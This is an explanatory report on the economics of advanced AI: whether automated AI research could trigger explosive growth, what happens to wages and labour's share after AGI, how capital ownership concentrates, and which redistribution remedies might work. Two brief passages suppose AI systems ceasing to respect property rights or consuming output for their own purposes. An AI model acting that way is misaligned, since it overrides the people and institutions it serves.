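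The engineers' estimate is almost certainly too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and because writing code is only part of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho believes, r doubles and the threshold drops to about 7 percent. The engineers' estimate would then exceed the threshold, but the survey's would not.

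The result suggests that AI has probably not yet reached the threshold for explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain from each point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points therefore understates the gain from the latest point. Chan and colleagues also think AI has not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

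Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. The last share matters most, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

Forecasts made before most of this evidence were cautious. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor without building it any faster than people would have.

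### Whether this route needs AGI

AI research is mostly digital work, and much of it has clear measures of success. An AI could do all of it without being able to nurse a patient or repair a roof, so a software explosion does not require AGI. It may not require AI that does all AI research either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for an explosion at the point where gains in research productivity outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. That point depends on the people, chips and AI in the whole research system and does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

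But an explosion in AI software might not cause one in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. They consider an acceleration in narrow abilities more likely in the near term. AI might then improve quickly in software and mathematics, where it can check its own answers and learn from them, but slowly in fields such as biology, where it has to wait for results from the real world. Even the narrow acceleration could be short, because a program that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most double its speed.

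Whether growth explodes across the economy depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another. Suppose AI took over all research and all other cognitive work, but no physical work. If cognitive workers earn about 60 percent of wages, machines' weight in production would rise from 40 to 76 percent (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60), which exceeds the 68 percent that Aghion, Jones and Jones's condition requires. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 and research needs no physical work, growth would therefore explode without AGI. With an elasticity of 0.5, physical work would hold back output, and growth could not keep accelerating until machines did that work too.

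A software explosion might remove that limit by producing AGI. An AI that made years of progress in a few months could learn to design and control robots, although someone would still have to build them. Korinek and colleagues' model of the US economy leaves out this possibility. Chan and colleagues think AI could also be far better than people at mathematics and hacking for a long time before it surpassed them in general.

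## Working out wages and labour's share of income after AGI

An economy with AGI could grow very fast and still pay workers no more than before. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios but hold steady or keep rising in other models with equally capable machines. Restrepo's model is a good starting point because it needs few assumptions about how tasks combine into output and shows what determines wages once machines can do any job. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

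### Restrepo's premises

The model has two premises. The first is AGI, meaning that for every kind of work, the compute needed to match a person eventually becomes finite and settles at a fixed amount. The second is that the stock of compute, which here includes the energy needed for physical work, grows without limit. Compute is the only form of capital, so workers receive all income before AI arrives.

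Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if fixing the amount of it would either stop output from growing indefinitely or make the work's price rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever with a fixed amount of it while its price stays below some ceiling. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

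This counts more kinds of work as bottlenecks than one might expect. In the task formula used in most of the earlier models, a task's value rises in proportion to output to the power 1/σ when the amount of the task stays fixed. If output grows a hundredfold, that value rises 10,000-fold when σ is 0.5, and still tenfold when σ is 2. Every task in the formula is therefore a bottleneck, even when tasks are substitutes (σ above 1). Work is supplementary only if the price people will pay for it levels off, however rich they become.

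### Why people do not keep the essential work

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not reserve bottleneck work for people. David Ricardo's theory seems to imply that AI would specialise in what it does relatively best and leave the rest to people, as trading countries do. But suppose AI ran the power stations and people did all the nursing. As compute grew, electricity would become more plentiful while the hours of nursing stayed fixed, so the price of nursing would keep rising. If AI needs 10 units of compute to do an hour of nursing, the owners of compute gain by moving some of it into nursing once that hour is worth more than 10 units can produce elsewhere.

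Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI plays that role in Restrepo's model.

### What sets wages

People can still work after that point, because compute that does nursing cannot do anything else. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + c₁·H₁ + c₂·H₂ + …)

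Q is the stock of compute and A is the output from one unit of compute. Each H is the number of people with a particular skill, and each c is the compute needed to replace one of them in the task they can do that requires the most compute. People specialise in that task because doing it saves the most compute, and their wage is A × c.

Suppose a unit of compute produces $3 of output an hour. A nurse does work that would otherwise take 10 units, so she earns $30 an hour. With 10,000 nurses and a million units of compute, output is $3.3 million an hour, and labour's share is 9 percent. If compute doubles, output rises to $6.3 million and labour's share falls to just under 5 percent, but a nurse still earns $30. Her wage doesn't change because, after AGI, the contributions of compute and labour are added together. Before AGI they were multiplied, so with exponents of 0.4 for compute and 0.6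 for labour, doubling compute would have raised wages by 32 percent.

This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. If replacing a potter takes 5 units of compute, potters can never earn more than $15 an hour, and nobody automates pottery while they earn less. According to Restrepo, people keep doing such work because there are already plenty of them to do it, which keeps their pay too low to justify using compute.

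*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, a *Fortune* article (Lichtenberg, 2026), makes Restrepo's result sound more reassuring than it is. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. He proves only that some supplementary work may be left to people, and he doesn't estimate how much work is supplementary.

### How much compute it would take for labour's share to collapse

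The formula puts an upper limit on labour's share:

labour share ≤ human compute / (Q + human compute)

Human compute is the computing power needed to replace everyone. As a rough illustration, suppose replacing one person takes 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range of estimates for the human brain that Restrepo cites. Replacing eight billion people would then take about 10^26 operations a second. Restrepo puts the world's installed compute at about 10^21, based on an estimate for early 2023.

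| Installed compute (operations a second) | Growth since early 2023 | Upper limit on labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | none | 99.999% |
| 10^25 | 10,000-fold | 91% |
| 10^26 | 100,000-fold | 50% |
| 10^27 | 1 million-fold | 9% |
| 10^28 | 10 million-fold | 1% |

The limit has no practical effect until compute has grown about 100,000-fold. That would take 17 years if compute doubled every year, or 45 years at the average pace of 1980 to 2007, when it grew a thousandfold.

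These dates are not forecasts. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, so the growth in the 50 percent row could be anywhere from 10,000-fold to 10 million-fold. An AI might also need far less computing than a brain to review a contract and far more to care for a patient. Labour's share can fall well below the limit long before the limit matters, and already has, because real economies contain other capital. The *Fortune* article gives 10^18 as the computing power of all human brains combined, but Restrepo's figure is for one brain. If the article's version were right, the limit would already be about 0.1 percent.

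### Whether workers as a group can lose

Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. He imagines that a representative 1 percent of workers leave to set up a zone without AGI, where they produce exactly as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they earn the old wages there. The rest of the economy loses what they were producing, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. Since a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, the move cannot raise total output, so their current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. The proof covers only total wages, so people in some occupations can still lose.

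It fails if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. The zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Suppose people and machines are interchangeable, and output depends on their combined number with a weight of 0.9 and on a fixed amount of land with a weight of 0.1. At first there are no machines, and out of every $100 of output, workers receive $90 and landowners $10. Then the economy adds 999 machines for every worker:

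| Recipient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $90 | $45 |
| Landowners | $10 | $5,010 |
| Owners of machines | $0 | $45,060 |

Workers' pay halves while output grows 500-fold. With so many machines, increasing their number by 20 percent a year lowers wages by 1.8 percent a year, unless better technology offsets the decline.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined this danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, and compared it to Thomas Malthus's account of a growing population pressing on limited land. In their version, machines are the newcomers competing with people for resources. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the result likewise depends on constant returns to scale in labour and capital, which scarce land rules out.

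Restrepo has two replies. The first is that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which would weaken the effect. The second is that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, as they do in the table. He adds that people own these other resources just as they own their labour. But many people own no land, so the second reply doesn't apply to someone who lives on wages alone.

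In *Discussion*, the formal response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a different objection, that the proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of it. A zone that reproduced today's economy would have to rent computers, and if AGI made compute more expensive, people there could earn less than they do now.

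The discussants also cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. Imas gives their examples in *What will be scarce?*. Accounting software took over bookkeepers' simpler tasks, which raised pay and left fewer people qualified for the job. Inventory systems lowered warehouse workers' pay and opened the job to more people by taking over the harder tasks. These cases show that further automation from today's starting point can lower wages, but they don't settle what full automation would do, because AGI would do both kinds of task.

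### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How wages reach these long-run levels depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. When compute is scarce, AI may be able to do a job for years before using it becomes worthwhile. Suppose replacing a nurse with a machine costs $100 an hour at first, while nurses earn $40. The cost falls and nurses' pay rises until the two meet at, say, $60. Hospitals then start using machines, and nurses' pay falls gradually with the cost of compute towards its long-run level. In occupations with several tasks, machines first take over those that need the least compute. Pay dips for a while as workers move to their remaining tasks, then recovers until machines take over the next task. Total wages rise throughout.

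When algorithms are the obstacle to automation, compute is already cheap by the time AI learns a job. If nurses earn $60 because only people can do their work, and the compute to replace them costs $30, their pay halves as soon as the software works. Pay always drops like this when an occupation loses its last human task. Total wages can also fall for a time if the savings from automation are small. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks AI has not yet learned may earn large temporary premiums.

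Both results assume that all work is a bottleneck and that using more compute in one part of the economy raises the value of labour in others. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to hold back some tasks and algorithms to hold back others. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than automation for some computer-vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

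The discussants also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Performance of ordinary processors improved 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, compared with 45-fold for more efficient hardware. If both kinds of progress ran out, doubling compute would mean doubling spending on it.

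That would delay the collapse of labour's share but might not prevent it, because machines that build more machines could keep adding to the stock of compute even if chips stopped improving.

### What automated science adds

Restrepo also considers an economy where AI does scientific research. Ideas get harder to find at a rate β, as in the last section, and compute grows at a fixed rate. In the long run:

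growth of technology = growth of compute / β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows 20 percent a year and β is 3.1, technology improves 6.5 percent a year and output grows 26.5 percent. Growth doesn't explode, but only because Restrepo fixes the growth rate of compute in advance, so a richer economy can't build compute faster.

Automated science also raises wages, which the summary "wages stagnate" leaves out. Better technology in this version multiplies everything the economy produces, including what people produce. A nurse's wage therefore rises with technology, by 6.5 percent a year in this example, which doubles it in about 11 years. Workers could become far richer than they are today even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, because output grows much faster than wages.

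The model also implies that about 23 percent of compute should go to research in the long run and the rest to production. This result uses the same numbers, plus a 2 percent annual discount on future benefits and a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. The research share should be higher during the transition if scientific knowledge lags behind what the available compute could discover.

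### Elastic capital and rising wages

Caselli and Manning reach a more optimistic result about wages in *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), without modelling AGI in detail. They assume constant returns to scale, competitive markets and an interest rate unaffected by new technology. New technology then raises average wages as long as machines and buildings do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. At least one type of worker must gain, and all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations.

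As in Korinek and colleagues' model, workers receive whatever part of the gain the owners of capital do not. Suppose an economy produces $100 with $350 of capital, and new technology lets the same inputs produce $10 more. If the return on capital stays the same, workers receive the whole $10. If it rises by about 3 percentage points, the owners of capital receive an extra $10 (350 × 0.029) and workers get none of the gain.

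The outcome therefore depends on the interest rate staying constant. A constant rate amounts to an unlimited elasticity of capital supply, the case in which the average wage does best in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for new technology to raise the rate permanently, but they compare economies that have stopped growing. In standard models, faster growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be much richer want to spend now rather than save. If growth rose by 10 percentage points, a 3-point rise in the interest rate would be modest. Their result is therefore more convincing for AI that improves the economy gradually than for the growth rates that AGI might bring.

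Caselli and Manning acknowledge further exceptions. Wages can fall if firms gain market power and raise their profit margins, or if robots need some rare material whose owners capture the gains. If robots became identical to people, labour would no longer be scarce. Their method would then give zero wages and zero prices, a state of "total abundance" that they say needs a different model. In the version published in 2019, they write that new technology is "unlikely" to lower all workers' wages, whereas they had ruled this out in the earlier version.

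Slow saving can also delay wage gains. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their main model, real wages fall at first, and the recovery can take generations.

In a model by Ray and Mookherjee (2020), robots can produce more robots, and labour's share of income tends to zero even though wages may rise forever. This happens because investors can keep buying claims on machines, but nobody can accumulate claims on other people's labour in the same way. People can raise their own earnings only by learning more valuable skills.

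### Services that people want from other people

All these models allow a machine to replace a person if it does the job well enough. Thompson and colleagues note that sport is an exception, because spectators care about human struggle. If no amount of compute could replace a person in such work, AGI in Restrepo's sense would be impossible. The discussants therefore suggest a looser definition, under which AI need only do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit. Most of Restrepo's conclusions about growth would still hold, but his ceiling on wages would no longer apply to work that only a person can do.

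In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows how even a mild preference for human services could keep labour's share high. He measures a consumer's satisfaction as:

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods, L is the amount of human services, and N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. Suppose each person starts with K and N at 10 and L at 1, so human services matter little. The table shows labour's share of spending as machine-made goods multiply. In one column the range of goods stays the same, and in the other inventors keep creating better ones, so N grows as fast as K.

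| Machine-made goods, relative to the start | Labour's share, same range of goods | Labour's share, ever better goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 9% | 9% |
| 2 times | 12% | 5% |
| 5 times | 52% | 2% |
| 10 times | 99% | 1% |

If the range of goods is fixed, people eventually have so much of everything that they would rather have a little more human service than twice as much of the rest, which keeps labour's share of income from collapsing. If new goods keep people from becoming satisfied, as Trammell expects, labour's share does collapse. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their extra income on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because rivals kept launching new drinks.

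Trammell gives other reasons to expect a low labour share. Natural beaches, flight paths and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, and would compete with human services for people's money. Lawsuits, wars and other contests would also draw spending away from human services, because each side wants more than its opponent however much both already have. Human services also take up customers' time, so even a free concert ticket has little value to someone who would have to give up far better entertainment to attend.

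Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind (Buteau, *Lessons from Alex Imas*), is more hopeful about jobs. He expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector", which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts.

His main evidence is that people buy different things as they get richer. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attribute over 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In the United States, the richest fifth of households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added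 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one.

Imas concedes that labour's share may fall, but argues that it will not shrink to zero. Trammell replies that today's rich show only what people buy when they have more money and the same choice of goods, whereas future consumers will also have new goods. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending. The art experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it compares human and AI versions of the same product.

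Imas also notes that nearly 50 million Americans work in relational jobs. But most of them work in fields such as education and care, where machines cannot yet do the whole job. Their number therefore doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a person once a machine could do the job equally well. A better test would be whether people keep choosing human teachers or therapists when an AI alternative is just as effective and much cheaper.

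Even if human services kept labour's share high, most workers might not benefit. Trammell points out that a few star entertainers could earn most of the wages, while everyone else's share of income shrank as it does in the standard models. The relational sector would support broad prosperity only if customers wanted the company and attention of ordinary people, such as nurses and teachers, as Imas expects they will.

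## Working out who owns the capital and how concentrated it becomes

If labour's share of income fell almost to zero, a country where every household owned the same amount of capital would stay equal, but most people would have almost no income in a country where a few families owned it all. The capital share would be the same in both countries, so to work out who becomes rich, a forecaster also has to know who owns capital now, how much different owners save and what returns they earn.

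### Who owns capital now

The richest 1 percent of US households held 31.7 percent of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). CBS News reports that this was the highest share since the Federal Reserve began tracking household wealth in 1989.

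Company shares are more concentrated still. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of publicly traded shares in 2023, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. These poorer households hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house gains little value from automation.

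The effect of a higher capital share therefore depends on which capital earns more. If AI raises the profits of listed companies, about $54 of every $100 that reaches American households goes to the richest 1 percent and $1 to the poorer half. If AI raised the return on all wealth equally, the richest 1 percent would get about $32 of every $100.

Concentration can also fall when share prices fall. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so a crash in AI shares would cost the rich most.

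### How saving and returns compound

A group's wealth grows each year by:

growth of wealth = (share of returns reinvested × rate of return) + (savings from wages ÷ wealth)

Suppose the richest 1 percent start with 32 percent of all wealth. The table covers those families and their heirs over 30 years and leaves out taxes.

| Assumption | Growth, richest 1% | Growth, everyone else | Share of richest 1% after 30 years |
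|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of 7% and 5%, all reinvested | 7% | 5% | 45% |
| The same, but the rich reinvest 80% and others 50% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 53% |
| Returns of 7% and 5%, and others also save from wages | 7% | 7% | 32% |
| Returns of 21% and 15%, all reinvested | 21% | 15% | 68% |

In the third row, everyone else saves enough from wages to add 2 percent to their wealth each year, which fully offsets their lower returns. Saving from wages therefore limits concentration, but this limit weakens as labour's share of income shrinks. The last row triples both returns, as very fast growth might, which also triples the gap between them, and concentration rises much further. If the gap had stayed at 2 points, with returns of 21 and 19 percent, the richest 1 percent would have ended up with only 44 percent of wealth.

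The rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel attribute part of the gap in returns to the fixed costs of some investments. Checking a start-up's technology costs about the same whether an investor puts in $10,000 or $100 million, so only large investors find it worthwhile.

### What models with a single owner leave out

Most growth models treat all households as one, as GATE does with its single planner. Such a model can predict capital's share of income, but not how wealth is divided among households.

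Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model that does predict the division. Every household starts with only its wages and builds up wealth by saving. Each year a fraction p of households lose everything, for instance because a business fails or an heir spends the fortune. The return on wealth settles at:

return = ρ + (p × γ × net capital share)

Here ρ is the minimum return people require to postpone spending, and γ measures how strongly they prefer to keep their spending steady over time. The net capital share is capital's share of income after deducting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

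Suppose 4 percent of households lose their wealth each year and γ is 2. If automation raises the net capital share from 20 to 30 percent, the return rises from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points above ρ. Fortunes that survive then grow by 1.2 percent a year instead of 0.8, in an economy that is otherwise not growing. Automation thus increases inequality both by raising capital's share of the country's income and by making large fortunes grow faster.

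Moll and colleagues fitted an extended version of the model to US data since 1980. In the fitted model, automation raised the top 1 percent's share of the top tenth's income from about 35 to 45 percent, which they report as a rise in "tail inequality" from 0.54 to 0.65. This rise is about three quarters of the increase that Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman measured.

Three quarters is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the whole fall in labour's share to automation. As *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes, the economist Matthew Rognlie found that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and higher profit margins. But the mechanism does not require anything close to AGI, since Moll and colleagues modelled the automation of routine jobs by ordinary software and equipment.

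### Trammell and Patel on full automation

Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality keeps growing unless wars, taxes or wasteful heirs interrupt it. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich bought more machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns on capital fell. Under full automation, machines can run without workers, so this limit on inequality disappears.

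Other forces that limit the concentration of wealth would weaken too. New founders now overtake people with inherited fortunes, but if AI systems do the work of founders, the profits would go to whoever owns those systems. Young people could no longer save from wages, so their wealth would depend on inheritance. Private firms, which most people cannot invest in, already hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

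Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. After full automation, they suggest the coefficient might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If saving rates and returns were unequal, it would keep rising.

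They conclude that only a worldwide tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth, could prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide because investors can move. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax country if the return is 5 percent, but less than a year if it is 100 percent. Taxes on land and minerals, which nobody can move, would not raise enough, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income.

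They later qualified this conclusion. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, could also equalise what people can spend, without discouraging saving. But the same few people would still own the capital and hold the power that comes with it.

### Economists' replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of income reaches zero only under extreme conditions. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers require a 3 percent return after that loss, an extra machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If it would earn less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

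Whether the labour share falls all the way to zero matters less for concentration than it seems. In his later essay for Forethought, Trammell points out that a labour share stuck below 5 percent would have much the same consequences as zero. A capital share of 70 percent would be less extreme but would still greatly increase shareholders' incomes.

Albrecht also objects that a capital tax would fall on workers. Suppose savers require a 5 percent return after tax, capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and capital receives 40 percent of income. If the government takes half the return, investment shrinks until capital earns 10 percent before tax.

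| Per $100 of output before the tax | No tax | 50% tax on returns |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $76 |
| Capital stock | $400 | $203 |
| Wages | $60 | $46 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $10 |

Even if workers received all the revenue, they would have $56 instead of $60. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because people can avoid it by saving less.

The example assumes that savers would supply any amount of capital at a 5 percent return and none at a lower one. In Moll and colleagues' model, savers save less when returns fall but do not stop, so owners bear part of the tax. The objection also weakens as automation advances, because workers have less in wages to lose. Under full automation, the main harm from the tax would be slower growth. If a dollar of capital produced 50 cents of output a year and 5 percent of capital wore out annually, a fall in saving from 40 to 30 percent of output would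 cut growth from 15 to 10 percent a year. Albrecht's argument is therefore a good reason not to tax capital heavily during the transition, but a weaker reason not to do so afterward.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One such assumption here is that governments, and the AI systems themselves, would keep respecting property rights when a handful of families owned nearly everything.

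### Monopoly profits and ordinary returns

Part of what AI companies earn may come from a lack of competition. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate the normal return, which is the minimum investors require to invest, from rents, which are any earnings above that. If investors require 8 percent a year on a $100 billion investment and it earns $30 billion a year, $8 billion is the normal return and $22 billion is rent. Taxing the rent would not deter the investment, but taxing the normal return would.

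In practice, it is hard to tell rent from a reward for taking risk. If only one in five AI companies succeeds, investors need a very large profit from the winner to cover their losses on the others. A tax office that looked only at the winner would mistake that reward for rent.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares competitive and monopolised AI. As AI improves, competition lowers its price, which benefits its users but also lowers the pay of workers it can replace. A monopolist charges more and sells less, so those workers lose less, but the economy also produces less. Early on, the monopolist's profit is too small to compensate the workers, so the government also has to tax the well-paid engineers who build AI. Later, a profit tax alone is enough. The model assumes that taxes on wages don't discourage work, so it probably makes compensation look easier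 than it would be.

Competition can remove above-normal profits, but the owners of data centres and robots would still earn a normal return. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect most income to go to these owners eventually. Software is easy to copy, so once AI can do all essential work, computers and robots become the scarce input. On this view, monopoly in AI software matters most during the transition, and breaking up AI companies would not stop capital from becoming concentrated.

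Listing AI companies on the stock market would help small investors earn the same returns as large ones, but mainly on growth after the listing. If a company grows from $10 billion to $1 trillion before it lists and then doubles, its early backers end up with 200 times their money, while people who buy at the listing double theirs. Many households also have nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

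### How much redistribution would keep workers whole

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI, because their smaller share of a larger economy comes to the same amount (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, calls this the central point of his own work on redistribution. The same arithmetic gives the transfer that would leave workers as a group no worse off:

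transfer as a share of GDP = 0.60 / (GDP relative to no AI) − labour share

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) applies this to three views of AI over ten years, compared with growth of 2 percent a year without AI. The last column adds the share of capital owners' gain that the transfer would take.

| View | Growth per year | Labour share | Transfer, share of GDP | Part of owners' gain |
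|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, after Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% | About 75% |
| Optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | None |
| Techno-optimist, after Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% | 9% |

Tabarrok stresses how small the transfer is in the last row, where labour receives less than a quarter of income. But the first row shows that redistribution is hardest when AI adds little to GDP. GDP there is only 1 percent higher than without AI, so workers lose if labour's share falls below 59.4 percent. Compensating them would take three quarters of what owners gained, which would give owners strong reason to resist.

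The calculation also treats workers as one group. In the extreme scenario, restoring the pay of cognitive occupations would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Tabarrok thinks this exaggerates the problem, since over ten years many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead. He also suggests replacing taxes on wages with taxes on consumption. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves them 55 cents. This assumes their share of consumption falls in line with their share of income. If it stayed at 70 percent, they would save only 30 cents.

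The formula also doesn't measure inequality. In the last row of the table, workers who received the full transfer would be exactly as well off as without AI, while owners' income before the transfer would be about four times its level without AI. Tabarrok's arithmetic shows that a country could afford to prevent losses, but it doesn't show that wealth would stay widely spread.

### What each remedy assumes

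ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, argues against changing the tax system in advance because displaced workers will probably move into new jobs, as they have before. That is reasonable if AI leaves plenty of work for people, but the other remedies are meant for the possibility that it doesn't.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount of cash without conditions. Growiec and colleagues point out that its effect depends on which tax pays for it, and that a fixed sum would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. They would link the payment to income from capital instead.

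Some proposals would fund a universal basic income (UBI) from AI profits. According to *An AI Capability Threshold for Funding a UBI*, raising the public's share of those profits from 15 to 33 percent would roughly halve the AI capability needed to fund it. At those shares, payments costing 5 percent of GDP would require AI profits of about 33 and 15 percent of GDP, respectively. Profits that large are unlikely if competition between AI companies is strong.

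Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes as the main source of revenue once labour's share of income has fallen. With a 25 percent tax on spending, $100 of savings buys $80 of goods, so the tax works like a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth plus a 20 percent tax on wages. It doesn't penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026), a US law review article, argues that such taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory response to inequality. They also depend on governments keeping the rate steady for decades, since the rich could otherwise delay spending until the rate was low.

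Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services sold to consumers but not the computers that produce them, because taxing the computers discourages useful investment. But if AI systems start to use much of the economy's output for their own purposes, they argue, governments would have to tax those systems' capital directly, because consumption taxes would miss that output. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent a year.

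Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in companies instead of cash. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to insurance, because it pays little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if AI transforms the economy. Growiec and colleagues favour it partly because the payments grow automatically with the capital stock. But people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

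A public investment fund could also pay for the transfer. In Tabarrok's 10 percent growth case, capital receives 77 percent of GDP, so a fund that owned about 7 percent of all capital would earn the required 5.3 percent of GDP, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The government would have to buy that stake before share prices reflected such growth, or take it from existing owners.

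Restrepo suggests that society could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns. Unlike land, however, chips wear out or become obsolete. If they lose 30 percent of their value a year, as Epoch AI assumes, a public stock worth $1 trillion would need $300 billion of new equipment every year to keep its value. The public would therefore have to keep investing and could not simply collect rent.

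Growiec and colleagues note that a 100 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would produce the same incomes as equal ownership. They expect equal ownership to work better, because private owners facing such a tax would hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby against the payments. Politics could obstruct any of these remedies. In *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Cowen warns that corruption might make large-scale redistribution impractical.

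### Countries that own little AI capital

Tabarrok's arithmetic uses GDP, which includes profits that go to foreigners. This can be badly misleading for a country that imports its AI. Suppose such a country produces $100, of which workers receive $40 and owners of capital $60, and foreigners own half the capital. Its residents receive $70. AI then raises output to $150 and capital's share of it to 80 percent, and foreigners now own three quarters of the capital. Workers receive $30 and domestic owners $30. GDP has grown by half, but residents' income has fallen to $60, and no redistribution among them can restore the lost $10.

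Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their plentiful labour much more productive. Cowen expects AI to make it harder for them to use low wages to attract export industries. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, each country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital per person it started with. Oil or minerals would help only a little, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half in South Africa.

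A government could still tax AI services where people buy them, as it already taxes other sales. Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal to make companies pay into a shared-ownership fund based on their sales in each country, so they could not avoid paying by moving their headquarters. Companies might pass part of the cost of either measure on to local customers through higher prices.

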